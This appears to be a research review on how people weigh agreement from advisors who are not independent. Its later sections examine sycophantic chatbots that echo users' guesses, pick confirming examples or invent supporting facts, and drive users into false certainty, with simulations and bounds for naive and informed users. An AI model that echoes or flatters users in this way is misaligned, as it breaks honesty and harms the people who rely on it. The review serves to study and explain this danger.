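The right-hand column roughly resembles the students' behaviour. A matching estimate from an independent advisor halves the typical error, which is a good reason to feel more confident. An estimate 40 percent away reduces the error very little for someone who adopts the midpoint. For someone who moves only 30 percent of the way, as people commonly do, the typical error is larger than it seemed before the advice, because the disagreement shows that the question is hard. A rational judge may therefore respond in roughly the same way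 as the students, gaining much more confidence after close advice and almost none after distant advice.

The students were wrong about where the advice came from because the researchers had deliberately misled them. These experiments show how readily people gain confidence when advice is close to their own estimates, but not whether they would gain too much from a truly independent advisor. A one-point rise in confidence on a seven-point scale doesn't correspond to any number of kilometres, and Schultze and colleagues say that new experiments with real advice would be needed to test whether the gains are appropriate.

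Yaniv and colleagues' participants are harder to excuse, because the header stated that the opinions had been selected for being close to their own. In a 2011 online comment on the study, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel noted that participants had no reason to suspect the advisors of conspiring, so the matching opinions gave them some comfort. But the advisors' honesty doesn't matter here. For almost any guess, a group of a hundred honest people will include three who agree with it, and the researchers had picked those three.

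There is something to say in the participants' defence. Selected opinions do contain a little information, since someone whose guess is very far out will find that even the closest opinions are some distance away. Random opinions that conflict can also reveal that a question is hard, so participants were not necessarily wrong to finish those trials no more confident than they had started. Neither point can justify the way they ranked the two kinds of trial. They were more confident, and more willing to bet, on the trials where their answers were less accurate, and the header told them enough to expect the reverse. Nearly all of the confidence they gained from selected opinions was therefore a confidence premium. (People don't always disregard such information completely: in *How Convincing Is a Crowd*, an independent consensus was slightly more convincing than a dependent one.)

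The larger the pool of opinions, the closer the nearest ones will be to any given guess. With 100 opinions, a participant who is 200 calories off will typically find the third-closest opinion 28 calories away, which might raise a doubt. With 10,000 opinions, the distance shrinks to about 0.3 calories. A chatbot that always repeats the user's estimate is the extreme case of this kind of selection, equivalent to an infinitely large pool. The distance is zero for every guess, so even someone who is wildly wrong gets no hint of it.

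## Do people discount advisors who are not independent?

When Yaniv and colleagues picked opinions to match participants' own, they told the participants they had done so, but the participants still became more confident. That result could be peculiar to one experiment, because participants had to work out for themselves how such selection affects a set of honest opinions. Other researchers have looked for correlation neglect, which means treating sources that share an origin as if they were independent. They tested a more familiar situation, in which participants can see that several advisors rely on the same source.

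### One estimate that arrives four times

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid people to guess accurately how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers each produced an estimate that was right on average but could be far off. One group of 47 people saw all four estimates. Another group of 47 saw computer A's estimate directly, but for each of the other three computers, they saw only an intermediary's average of that computer's estimate and computer A's. In one of the ten rounds, the numbers were as follows.

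| Group | Computer A | Second number | Third number | Fourth number | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 12 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 7.75 |
| Estimates mixed with A's | 12 | 10.5 | 11 | 6 | 9.88 |

A participant in the second group could recover each hidden estimate by doubling the intermediary's report and subtracting computer A's number. A report of 10.5, for example, gives 2 × 10.5 − 12 = 9. Both groups therefore had the same information, and the best answer for both was 7.75. Someone who averages the second row gives computer A 62.5 percent of the weight instead of 25 percent, because its 12 is part of all four numbers.

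Enke and Zimmermann explained the intermediaries with a diagram and had participants calculate some example reports before they began. Even so, the median answer in this round was 9.2 in the second group, compared with 8 in the first. (The true number happened to be 10, so here the mistake brought people closer to it. Over the whole experiment the second group earned less, 10.25 euros on average against 12.92.)

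To combine the rounds, the researchers scored each answer from 0 (correcting fully for the mixing) to 1 (averaging the numbers as they stand). The median score was 0.05 with separate estimates and 0.68 with mixed ones. Tripling the payment for accuracy hardly changed this, so laziness doesn't seem to be the explanation. In a statistical model that sorted participants into two types, 17 percent belonged to a type that made almost no error, and the rest to a type that removed only about a fifth of the double-counting.

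Each intermediary in this experiment partly echoes computer A's number, as a chatbot might partly echo a user's guess. If a user gave three chatbots the same guess, each moved its answer halfway towards it, and the user then averaged the guess with their answers, the user would make the same mistake as most of Enke and Zimmermann's participants. The main difference is that computer A's number wasn't the participants' own opinion, so they had no pride in it.

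In variations on the experiment, participants could evidently correct for intermediaries who exaggerated by a known amount, but not for intermediaries who had all heard the same thing. In one variation, the intermediaries passed on the separate estimates but multiplied each by 1.5, and participants corrected for this almost perfectly. In another, Enke and Zimmermann added a known constant to each mixed report. Participants generally subtracted the constant but neglected the mixing as before. Likewise, a chatbot user might know that chatbots flatter people and discount the praise, but not ask where the agreement came from.

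Most people can apparently correct for a shared source once they think about it, but they don't think about it unprompted. The median score fell to 0 when the instructions advised people to work out the average of the computers' own estimates, so the arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. The score also fell to 0 in a less complex version of the task. A hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries do, and what that implies for their estimates, lowered it to 0.09 without adding any new information.

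Experience and competition didn't prompt them either. Enke and Zimmermann had 288 people trade assets that were worth the true number, and told them that value after every round. For the half who received mixed estimates, the median score was 0.69. Market prices were often too high when computer A's estimate was high and too low when it was low.

### Several reports, one source

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) had people read short articles and rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100. Each of the five experiments split 240 participants into three groups. The baseline group read one article for the claim and one against it. The other two groups read four articles for it and one against. The four favourable articles cited four different experts or organisations in one of these groups, and all cited the same one in the other.

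Someone who cares only about original sources should be no more convinced by four articles that cite the same expert than by one of those articles. The table shows how much higher agreement was than in the baseline group.

| Experiment | Topic | Four sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Japan's economy, news articles | 15 points | 13 points |
| 2 | A Swedish tax policy, student essays | 12 points | 11 points |
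| 3 | Japan's economy, sources recalled first | 14 points | 11 points |
| 4 | Japan's economy, only people who had said that separate sources are more believable | 20 points | 14 points |
| 5 | A bear on a school campus, news articles | 23 points | 4 points |

In the first four experiments, the difference between the two columns was not statistically significant. Participants were good at picking out the cited sources from a list, and the result held among those who did so perfectly, so forgetfulness doesn't explain it. In the third experiment, they picked out the sources just before giving their opinion. In the fourth, they first considered an imaginary case in which several articles cite either different sources or the same one. Half said the articles with different sources would be more believable, a third saw no difference, and the rest preferred a single source. Many of those who favored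 different sources evidently didn't apply that principle when they then judged the actual articles.

The single source was a little less convincing in every experiment, so Yousif and colleagues' summary that people were "equally confident" is slightly too strong. The 6-point gap in the fourth experiment was too small to detect reliably with about 40 people in each group. When the researchers removed the most extreme answers from the third experiment, the single source was significantly less convincing, and a repeat of that experiment gave the same result. A fairer summary is that people discounted the repeated source by between a tenth and a third, when on a strict view they should have discounted the repetition entirely.

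But the strict view may be wrong, because four journalists who all quote the same economist may have chosen that economist for being unusually reliable. Their choice would then be evidence, as Coady's argument about meta-expertise implies. Yousif and colleagues used student essays in their second experiment to weaken this objection, since students can't check an economic forecast. The researchers concede that students might still have picked the most persuasive source.

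### When people do notice

The result was different in the bear experiment, where the sources were students who said that a bear either was or wasn't on their school's campus. Participants gave four articles quoting one student almost no more credit than one article, discounting the repetition by more than 80 percent. Three extra reporters who weren't there clearly add nothing to what one witness saw, but it is much harder to say what an extra article adds to an economist's forecast.

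In *Utilizing simple cues to informational dependency*, Mercier and Miton suggest that such differences arose through evolution, because people respond to signs of dependence that were present and reliable while humans were evolving and tend to overlook others. Hearsay is plausibly one such sign, and participants in their experiments did discount a majority whose members all owed their opinion to the same hearsay. The evolutionary account is hard to distinguish from a simpler one, that people notice dependence when they can picture who saw what. Both predict that a blue hyperlink repeated across four articles will have little effect.

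Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) revisited the illusion of consensus. Connor Desai reports in Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”* that it shrank when people learned how the original sources had used evidence, but only when the researchers strongly emphasised that the sources were independent. Without such emphasis, few people seem to care whether sources are independent. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd*, only 23 percent of participants consistently preferred an independent consensus.

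Strueder and Windschitl, in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, made it very obvious whether advisors were independent. Participants estimated a doubles team's chances in a company tennis tournament, using forecasts from two scouts. The company had paired the players at random, so one player's skill revealed nothing about the other's. For some matches both scouts had watched both players, and for others each scout had watched a different player. In the first study, with 241 participants, the two scouts always gave the same forecast, and participants gave an estimate after each scout's forecast.

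If two scouts have watched different players and both think a win is likely, the team's chances should be better than either forecast suggests, because each scout has found a separate reason for optimism. Participants partly understood this. On a nine-point scale, the second forecast moved them 0.38 points further from the middle when the scouts had watched different players and 0.22 points when they had watched the same ones. Some movement is reasonable even when the scouts watched the same players, since the second might have noticed if the first had misjudged them.

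Whether the forecasts were in words or numbers had a larger effect than whether they were independent. A second forecast in words, such as "rather likely", moved people 0.45 points, while one in numbers, such as "70% probability", moved them 0.15. In the other study, where the scouts differed slightly, the figures were 0.39 and 0.19. People tend to average two numbers, but they seem to treat two vague phrases that point the same way as stronger evidence than one. Chatbots mostly answer in words, so a user who says something is likely and hears the chatbot agree that it is likely may be especially prone to count the same opinion twice.

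The cues that worked in these experiments showed people what each source had seen or made them consider what it could have added. Better pay didn't help, and neither did remembering the source's name or agreeing in principle that independence matters. The tenant had an excellent cue, having typed "30 days" herself a few seconds earlier, but nothing on her screen connected those words with the "yes" below them. Yaniv and colleagues' header didn't help either, perhaps because participants had to work out for themselves why the selection mattered, whereas in Enke and Zimmermann's hint they were told to think about the implications. No experiment here has compared the two directly.

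### Choosing advisors and weighing their advice

Wanzel, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Do judges prefer advisors with dependent or independent errors?*, examined in six studies which advisors people choose and how much weight they give them. When participants could choose between advisors whose errors depended on one another and advisors whose errors didn't, they preferred the dependent ones only if this didn't reduce accuracy. But when they received both kinds of advice in turn, they generally gave more weight to the dependent advisors, even when these were less accurate.

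*Do we prefer consensual advice* (Wanzel, 2018) had concluded more broadly that people prefer interdependent opinions even when they are less accurate. The later paper limits this to the weight people give to advice they have already received. People choosing an advisor may think about how good the advisor is, whereas people who already have the advice look at the numbers in it.

Wanzel and colleagues attribute the extra weight given to advisors who are not independent mostly to where the judge's own estimate falls relative to theirs. Suppose a judge estimates an air distance at 1,000 kilometres. Three independent advisors might say 900, 1,250 and 1,700. The judge's figure lies within that range, so it looks reasonable and the judge has little reason to change it. Three advisors who have consulted the same faulty map might say 1,380, 1,400 and 1,430. The judge's figure now lies outside the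 advisors' range, so the judge moves towards their estimates.

A judge's estimate often falls outside the range of the advisors' estimates. If a judge and three advisors are equally accurate and independent of one another, the judge's estimate will be the highest or lowest of the four half of the time. If the advisors' errors have a correlation of 0.8 with one another but none with the judge's, this rises to 78 percent. A judge who revises whenever their estimate falls outside the advisors' range will therefore revise more often when the advisors are correlated, even though the advisors' agreement is then weaker evidence.

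An echo can't isolate a user, because it matches the user's own estimate. The danger that Wanzel and colleagues describe is greater for a careful user who asks several chatbots a neutral question. If the chatbots have learned from the same out-of-date web page, they will give nearly the same wrong answer, and a user who had the right answer may abandon it.

### How people learn whom to trust

Outside experiments, people don't get diagrams showing which advisors share a source. They have to judge an advisor from experience, often without ever learning the right answers. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) studied how people do this.

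Suppose a judge answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy *a*, and an advisor answers them independently with accuracy *b*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$\Pr(\text{agree}) = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

If the judge is right more than half of the time, the judge and advisor agree more often as the advisor's accuracy rises. Agreement is therefore a valid but weak sign of accuracy. For a judge who is right 70 percent of the time, a 20-point increase in the advisor's accuracy raises the rate of agreement by only 8 points.

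Pescetelli and Yeung's participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and judged which contained more. The program adjusted the difficulty until each person was right about 70 percent of the time. After each answer, one of several virtual advisors gave an opinion, and participants could revise their answer. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

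In the first experiment, with 46 people, each advisor answered independently and was right on either 80 or 60 percent of trials. Participants rated the accurate advisors as more competent and followed them more, and feedback made no reliable difference to either effect. Among participants without feedback, the difference in ratings narrowly missed statistical significance, but the accurate advisors clearly influenced their answers more. People can evidently learn something about advisors' reliability without seeing the correct answers.

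The second experiment, with another 46 people, varied agreement and accuracy separately. The program generated the advisor's answer after the participant had answered, so that the advisor agreed with right and wrong answers at different rates. This produced four advisors, each 80 or 60 percent accurate and each agreeing with the participant on 80 or 60 percent of trials. The last two columns of the table, calculated from those rates, show how sure a participant who is right 70 percent of the time should be after hearing from each advisor.

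| Advisor | Agrees with right answers | Agrees with wrong answers | Justified confidence after agreement | Justified confidence after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, agrees on 80% | 93% | 50% | 81% | 25% |
| 80% accurate, agrees on 60% | 79% | 17% | 92% | 38% |
| 60% accurate, agrees on 80% | 79% | 83% | 69% | 75% |
| 60% accurate, agrees on 60% | 64% | 50% | 75% | 63% |

The agreeable but inaccurate advisor is almost useless. It agrees with wrong answers slightly more often than with right ones, so its agreement should make a participant slightly less confident. Agreement from the accurate advisor that often disagrees is stronger evidence that an answer is right than agreement from any other advisor.

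Participants without feedback, by contrast, rated the agreeable advisors as more competent, and accuracy had no detectable effect on their ratings. On that basis, the useless advisor would rank above the most informative one. More accurate advisors did change participants' confidence more, though agreeableness had a larger effect.

When participants got feedback, accuracy affected their ratings much more. But among equally accurate advisors, they still gave higher ratings to the ones who agreed with them more often, and followed their advice more. Since the feedback tone let them judge accuracy directly, they seem to have valued agreement for its own sake. Advisors who usually agreed also had more influence on the trials where they disagreed.

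Pescetelli and Yeung think that people without feedback use their own confidence instead. An advisor who contradicts an answer you are certain of is probably wrong, but you learn little about the advisor from a contradiction when you are guessing. Because people tend to feel surer when they are right, those who give more weight to agreement on answers they feel sure of can partly distinguish an accurate advisor from an agreeable one. This would explain why the advisors' accuracy still affected participants' behaviour in the second experiment.

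In a third experiment, with 48 people in the analysis, three advisors were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often. They differed only in when they agreed with correct answers. One did so more often when the participant was confident, one when the participant was unsure, and one equally often in both cases. People with feedback gave the highest ratings to the advisor who agreed more when they were unsure, which is when a second opinion is most useful. As predicted, people without feedback instead gave the highest ratings to the advisor who agreed more when they were confident. The groups were small, and not every comparison was significant.

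Chatbots may behave like that last advisor. Botas and colleagues found that many models reply more confidently when the user's message is more confident, so they will often agree most confidently when the user already feels sure. Someone who judges advisors the way Pescetelli and Yeung describe will take this confident agreement as a sign of competence.

### How often should an independent advisor agree with you?

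The agreement formula also gives users a rough check on their advisors. Since even a perfect advisor agrees with a user who is right 70 percent of the time on only 70 percent of questions, no independent advisor can be expected to agree with that user more often. Anyone who tries to calculate an advisor's accuracy from 80 percent agreement gets an impossible answer:

$$b = \frac{0.80 - (1 - 0.7)}{2 \times 0.7 - 1} = 1.25$$

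An accuracy of 125 percent is impossible, so the assumption of independence was wrong. The advisor must be agreeing with some of your mistakes, either because it echoes your views or because it makes the same mistakes.

Suppose you answer a share *a* of questions correctly and the advisor agrees with you on a larger share *r*. Agreement with your correct answers can cover at most a share *a* of the questions, so agreement with your wrong answers must cover at least *r* − *a*. The advisor therefore endorses at least (*r* − *a*)/(1 − *a*) of your mistakes, and its agreement can justify an average confidence of at most *a*/*r*. This holds even when questions have more than two possible answers. For someone who is right 70 percent of the time, the limits are as follows.

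| Advisor's agreement rate | Smallest possible share of your mistakes it endorses | Highest justified confidence after "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 100% |
| 80% | 33% | 88% |
| 90% | 67% | 78% |
| 95% | 83% | 74% |
| 100% | 100% | 70% |

If the tenant is right about 70 percent of the legal points she raises and her chatbot agrees with 90 percent of them, its agreement can't justify her final confidence of 90 percent. She can work this out without knowing any tenancy law or how the chatbot works.

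These figures are best cases. Two of the advisors in Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment each agreed with participants on 80 percent of trials, but their agreement justified only 81 and 69 percent confidence, rather than the best-case 88 percent. An advisor whose agreement rate is above the ceiling can still be useful but cannot be independent.

An agreement rate below the ceiling doesn't establish independence, because this check detects only heavy echoing. The inaccurate advisor who agreed on 60 percent of trials was well below the 70 percent ceiling, but an independent advisor with the same accuracy would have agreed on only 54 percent. In the echo model from earlier in the report, a chatbot with an accuracy of 0.8 on yes-or-no questions can echo this user about a fifth of the time before its agreement rate exceeds 70 percent.

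It also takes a fair number of questions. Over 20 questions, a perfect independent advisor would agree with this user on 14 on average, but on 18 or more about 1 time in 28 by chance. The count should include only questions in which the user stated an opinion, including the dull ones that are easy to forget.

The user's own accuracy is the hardest figure to obtain. If the tenant believes she is right 90 percent of the time, a chatbot that agrees with her on 90 percent of questions will look like an independent advisor who never makes a mistake. To find out that she is actually right 70 percent of the time, she has to learn the correct answers to some of her questions from a source other than the chatbot.

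## Can a rational user be misled by an AI that keeps agreeing?

Most participants in the experiments so far could have corrected for advisors who weren't independent, but didn't. Two papers from 2026 argue that a chatbot that echoes its user's views can mislead even someone who never makes that mistake. Each describes a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly and still ends up almost certain of something false. How worrying this is depends on what the user believes about the chatbot.

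### A chatbot that draws its examples from your guess

Batista and Griffiths consider a user who is looking for a pattern and has already seen some data, *d*₀. Bayes' rule gives her a degree of belief in each hypothesis *h*, written p(*h* | *d*₀). She tells the chatbot one guess, *g*, chosen with probability equal to her belief in it. The chatbot replies with a new example, *d*₁, and she updates her beliefs.

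An unbiased chatbot ignores *g* and takes its example from the world. As such examples accumulate, she becomes certain of the true hypothesis, provided that it was among those she considered. A sycophantic chatbot instead produces the kind of example one would expect to see if *g* were true. She doesn't know this, so she treats the example as if it had come from the world. Her new belief in any hypothesis *h*, averaged over the guesses she might make and the examples she might get, is then

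$$\sum_{d_1}\sum_{g} \frac{p(d_1 \mid h)\,p(h \mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'} p(d_1 \mid h')\,p(h' \mid d_0)}\; p(d_1 \mid g)\,p(g \mid d_0) = p(h \mid d_0)$$

The fraction is her belief after seeing *d*₁. The product of the two factors after it is the probability that she guesses *g* and the chatbot then offers *d*₁. Summing that product over all guesses gives the fraction's denominator, so the two cancel. The remaining terms sum to her original belief.

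Suppose the tenant is 70 percent sure of "30 days", and each example has a 60 percent chance of favouring the view the chatbot drew it from and a 40 percent chance of favouring the opposite view. The first example then has a 54 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) of favouring 30 days. Her confidence rises to 78 percent if it does and falls to 61 percent if it doesn't, so on average it stays at 70 percent.

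Each individual tenant's belief moves away from 70 percent, though. Each example shifts her belief, which makes her more likely to state the same view next time and so to get another example in its favour. Whatever the legal limit actually is, about 70 in every 100 such tenants will end a long conversation almost certain that it is 30 days, and the other 30 will end almost certain that it isn't.

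Average confidence stays the same only if people state each view as often as their confidence in it warrants, as Batista and Griffiths assume. A tenant who is 70 percent sure is more likely to say "30 days" every time. Her confidence then rises on average to 71 percent after one example, and typically to over 99 percent after 50, so Batista and Griffiths' assumption produces the milder effect.

The user couldn't detect the problem from the examples alone. They have the same probabilities as an honest chatbot's examples would if someone had picked the true answer at random according to her initial beliefs. The only sign of trouble is that the examples depend on what she said, which she can notice only by comparing each reply with the message before it.

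### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the theory on 557 people recruited online, using a version of a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Everyone first saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind it. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but 2-4-6 suggests narrower rules, such as "numbers that go up by two". Participants told a chatbot their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. They did this for three rounds, and the chatbot gave them a new sequence at the start of the second and third.

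The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in every condition, but its hidden instructions about which sequences to show differed. All the sequences were supposed to obey the true rule. For a participant who had guessed "goes up by two", a confirming sequence might be 8-10-12 and a disconfirming one 2-8-14.

| Sequences the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers from a fixed list | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
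| Chosen to break the participant's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instruction on choosing (default GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth condition, the chatbot had instructions to praise participants' thinking but none about which sequences to show. In that group, 11.8 percent found the rule.

The largest difference is between the default chatbot and the random list. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot, and most of those who still missed it seem to have learned that their first idea was wrong. A sequence in no particular order can rule out "goes up by two", "goes up by equal steps" and "goes up" at once, which may be why the random list worked better than sequences aimed at one guess.

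Some of the other comparisons are weaker. Batista and Griffiths predicted that sequences chosen to fit the participant's rule would produce fewer discoveries than sequences chosen to break it, but the difference (8.4 against 14.1 percent) was not statistically significant. The default chatbot did significantly worse than the disconfirming one, but only narrowly and on a one-sided test. They also report that the default and confirming chatbots had statistically equivalent effects, but their test counted differences in confidence of up to 11.3 points as equivalent, and neither group's confidence rose by that much.

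More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1 percent never gave a final rating, compared with 1.8 percent in the confirming group. This can't explain the main result. If every missing person in the random group had gained 50 points, the group's average would still have fallen by about 40. If a fifth of the group had left without a final guess, and all of them would have failed, the discovery rate would still have been about 24 percent.

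The default group became more confident, as the theory predicts, but did not trust the chatbot as completely as the theory's user does. There are 125,000 ways to choose three even numbers from 2 to 100 in order, allowing repeats, and only 48 of them go up by two each time. Someone who took 8-10-12 for a random draw should therefore have counted it as 2,600 times more likely under "even numbers going up by two" than under "even numbers", and two such sequences should have left almost no doubt. The default group's confidence rose by 5.4 points. Participants had limited room to rise, since their average confidence must have started at 57 or more for the random group's to fall so far, but the gain still looks small for people who believed that the examples were random.

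Batista and Griffiths point out that the task was also abstract and had low stakes. But it isolated one way a chatbot can mislead without saying anything false, since a sequence like 8-10-12 obeys the true rule.

### Simulating a hundred rounds of agreement

Eugene Torres, an accountant, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025 and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) cite almost 300 such documented cases and ask whether sycophancy could cause them even if the user's reasoning is sound.

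In the model, a question has two possible answers, and the user starts with equal confidence in each. In every round she states one of them, with a probability equal to her confidence in it. The bot then sees two facts, each with a 60 percent chance of favouring the true answer, and tells her about one. The echo rate is the chance that, in a given round, the bot reports whatever best supports the answer she has just stated, whichever answer that is. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.

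The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven echo rates, from 0 to 1. They counted the conversations in which the user became at least 99 percent sure of the false answer at any point. Each fact changes a trusting user's odds by a factor of 1.5, so she has to hear 12 more facts for the false answer than for the true one to become that sure.

The simulations included two kinds of user and two kinds of bot. A naive user assumes the bot never echoes her view. An informed user knows that it might, starts out treating every echo rate as equally likely, and updates that estimate as she goes. One kind of bot may invent a fact when it echoes, while the other can only choose between the two true facts.

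| User | Bot | Risk of reaching 99% confidence in the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | May invent facts | Rises with the echo rate, to 50% when the bot always echoes |
| Naive | Selects true facts | Rises more slowly, but is already higher at an echo rate of 0.1 than with an honest bot |
| Informed | May invent facts | Much lower; higher than with an honest bot at echo rates from 0.1 to 0.5, and declining from 0.6 |
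| Informed | Selects true facts | Lower than for the naive user; higher than with an honest bot at echo rates of 0.2 and above, and rising |

Chandra and colleagues also tried a bot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled naive users too, but less often than the sycophantic bot at every echo rate above zero. Its errors don't build on one another, because a user's mistaken opinion doesn't make the bot more likely to support it.

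The naive user's risk can also be calculated exactly if the conversation has no time limit.

| Echo rate | Bot that may invent facts | Bot that selects true facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

A limit of 100 rounds lowers some of these figures. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, re-ran the simulation for the inventing bot with 50 rounds and got 44.5 percent at an echo rate of 0.8 and 50.6 percent at a rate of 1.

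If the first few facts from an honest bot happen to favour the false answer, later ones tend to bring the user back towards the truth, because 60 percent of them favour it. An echoing bot weakens this correction. Once she is nearly sure of the false answer, she states it almost every round, and she hears a fact for the true answer only when the bot doesn't echo and the fact happens to favour the truth. With an inventing bot, the probability of that is 0.6 × (1 − *s*), where *s* is the echo rate. When *s* is greater than one sixth, the probability is below one half, so she tends to become even more sure of the false answer.

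A bot that can only select true facts is less able to mislead the user. If both of its facts support the truth, which happens 36 percent of the time, it has to report one of them whatever the user thinks. A user who is nearly sure of the false answer keeps drifting towards it only if this bot's echo rate is above 42 percent.

These thresholds make it important to choose a realistic echo rate. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50 to 70 percent, citing a 2025 study of leading models. But Liu and colleagues' results imply much lower rates for Doubao when it reasoned before answering, about 28 percent for correct opinions and 13 percent for incorrect ones. Even the naive user would tend to recover from an early run of misleading facts at an echo rate of 13 percent, but not at 60 percent.

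### Why a moderate echo is harder to notice

The informed user's risk from the inventing bot is highest at moderate echo rates. While she is undecided, she sometimes states one answer and sometimes the other. An honest bot will agree with her about half the time, and a bot that always echoes will agree every time. An honest bot would agree ten times in a row in only about 1 in 1,000 conversations, so she soon learns to ignore the constant echo. A bot with an echo rate of 0.4 will agree about 7 times in 10. An honest bot agrees at least that often in 17 percent of conversations, so she can't yet tell the two apart. She also has good reason to keep listening to the moderate bot, because it gives her real information in most rounds.

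Her task gets harder once she has made up her mind and keeps stating the same answer. The next table shows how often each bot supports her answer.

| Bot | If her answer is true | If her answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60% | 40% |
| May invent facts, echo rate 1/3 | 73% | 60% |
| May invent facts, echo rate 0.9 | 96% | 94% |
| Selects true facts, echo rate 1 | 84% | 64% |

Suppose the bot supports her in 60 percent of rounds. She may be right and talking to an honest bot, or wrong and talking to one that echoes her a third of the time. More rounds won't help her decide, because both cases produce the same rate of support. But support in 94 percent of rounds would rule out an honest bot.

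The last row suggests why the bot that selects true facts becomes more dangerous to the informed user as its echo rate rises. Even when it echoes in every round, it supports a wrong user only 64 percent of the time, close to the rate at which an honest bot supports a correct user. Chandra and colleagues also suspect that selective truths are harder to detect statistically than inventions. Stopping a chatbot from making things up therefore helps a naive user a great deal, but it also removes some of the evidence an informed user could have used to detect the echoing.

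### Are these users really ideal?

The naive user applies Bayes' rule correctly, but she starts with a false belief about the bot that she can never revise. She assigns probability 1 to the bot's echo rate being zero, so even a thousand consecutive agreements couldn't make her suspicious. Batista and Griffiths' user has the same blind spot, and they say that the user is unaware of the bias. Such a user can be called rational if that means only that her conclusions follow from her assumptions, but her error doesn't show that someone with reasonable assumptions would be misled.

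The informed user is a better test, and there is a limit to how often she can go wrong. Let

$$M_t = \frac{\Pr(\text{replies up to round } t \mid \text{the false answer is correct})}{\Pr(\text{replies up to round } t \mid \text{the true answer is correct})}$$

where both probabilities average over all the echo rates she considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Because she starts at 50:50, *M* is always equal to her odds in favour of the false answer. It begins at 1 and has to reach 99 before she is 99 percent sure.

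To find the average value of *M* after the next reply, multiply each possible new value by the probability of the reply that produces it. If *r* stands for the reply, this gives

$$\sum_r \Pr(r \mid \text{true}, \text{past}) \times M_t\,\frac{\Pr(r \mid \text{false}, \text{past})}{\Pr(r \mid \text{true}, \text{past})} = M_t$$

The probabilities under the true answer cancel, and those under the false answer add up to 1, so the average of *M* stays at 1 however long the conversation lasts. If each conversation were stopped as soon as *M* reached 99, and more than 1 in 99 ended this way, those conversations alone would bring the average above 1, since *M* can't be negative. The chance that she ever becomes 99 percent sure of the false answer is therefore at most 1/99, or about 1 percent.

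This is a case of Ville's inequality, which *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) states for any quantity that behaves like *M*. Statisticians use it to check results while an experiment is still running. It lets them check the evidence in website tests after every observation without raising the rate of false alarms, according to *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026). *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) applies the same bound to medical trials. Likewise, a user can't get around the limit by chatting until she feels sure.

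*A Bayes Factor Framework for Unified Parameter Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2024) gives two conditions for the bound. First, the model of the data must be right, which is why the bound doesn't protect the naive user. Second, if the model contains an unknown quantity, here the echo rate, the bound holds only on average over the prior for that quantity. The informed user's risk can therefore exceed 1 percent at some echo rates if it is lower at others, but her average risk between echo rates of 0.1 and 0.5 can't exceed 2.5 percent.

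In Konigsberg's re-run, informed users ended up 99 percent sure of the false answer in fewer than 0.2 percent of conversations at every echo rate tested. These conversations lasted only 50 rounds, and Konigsberg counted only final beliefs, so the risk in the original simulation would be somewhat higher. If the conversation can go on indefinitely, a naive user's risk with an inventing bot averages about 28 percent across all echo rates, about 28 times the limit on an informed user's risk.

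Even an honest bot would, through bad luck, leave a user 99 percent sure of the false answer in up to 0.8 percent of conversations. Anyone whose 99 percent confidence is well founded should expect to be wrong about once in a hundred times. Chandra and colleagues are right that sycophancy can raise an informed user's risk above what it would be with an honest bot, and that small increases matter when a billion people use chatbots. But an informed user won't be wrong more often, on average, than her confidence implies.

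Chandra and colleagues compare a rational user to the judge in an economic model called Bayesian persuasion. Suppose 45 percent of defendants are guilty and a judge convicts anyone who seems at least 90 percent likely to be. A prosecutor who reveals everything gets 45 percent of defendants convicted. Another prosecutor can design the investigation so that one innocent defendant looks just as guilty as every nine who are, and get 50 percent convicted. The judge knows about this and convicts anyway because her standard allows one wrongful conviction in ten, but the prosecutor can't get her to exceed that rate.

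The limit is also looser for people who need less certainty to be convinced, or who start out wrong. If the tenant is 70 percent sure of 30 days and the legal figure is 21, she has at most a 2.4 percent chance of ever becoming 99 percent sure, but up to a 26 percent chance of becoming 90 percent sure. Even perfect reasoning gives her little protection against moderate overconfidence in a view she already held.

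### Learning about the world and the chatbot together

Each reply from the chatbot is evidence about both the tenant's legal question and how often the chatbot echoes her view. She has to update both beliefs at once, because how strongly a "yes" supports her view of the law depends on how readily the chatbot agrees.

Suppose a user thinks her chatbot is equally likely to be an echo or an independent advisor that is right 80 percent of the time. She asks it about a series of unrelated yes-or-no points of law, each time stating a view that she holds with 70 percent confidence. An independent advisor would agree with her 62 percent of the time, and an echo would always agree.

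| Replies so far, all "yes" | Probability that it is an echo | Justified confidence in each view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 78% |
| 3 | 81% | 74% |
| 5 | 92% | 72% |
| 10 | 99% | 70% |

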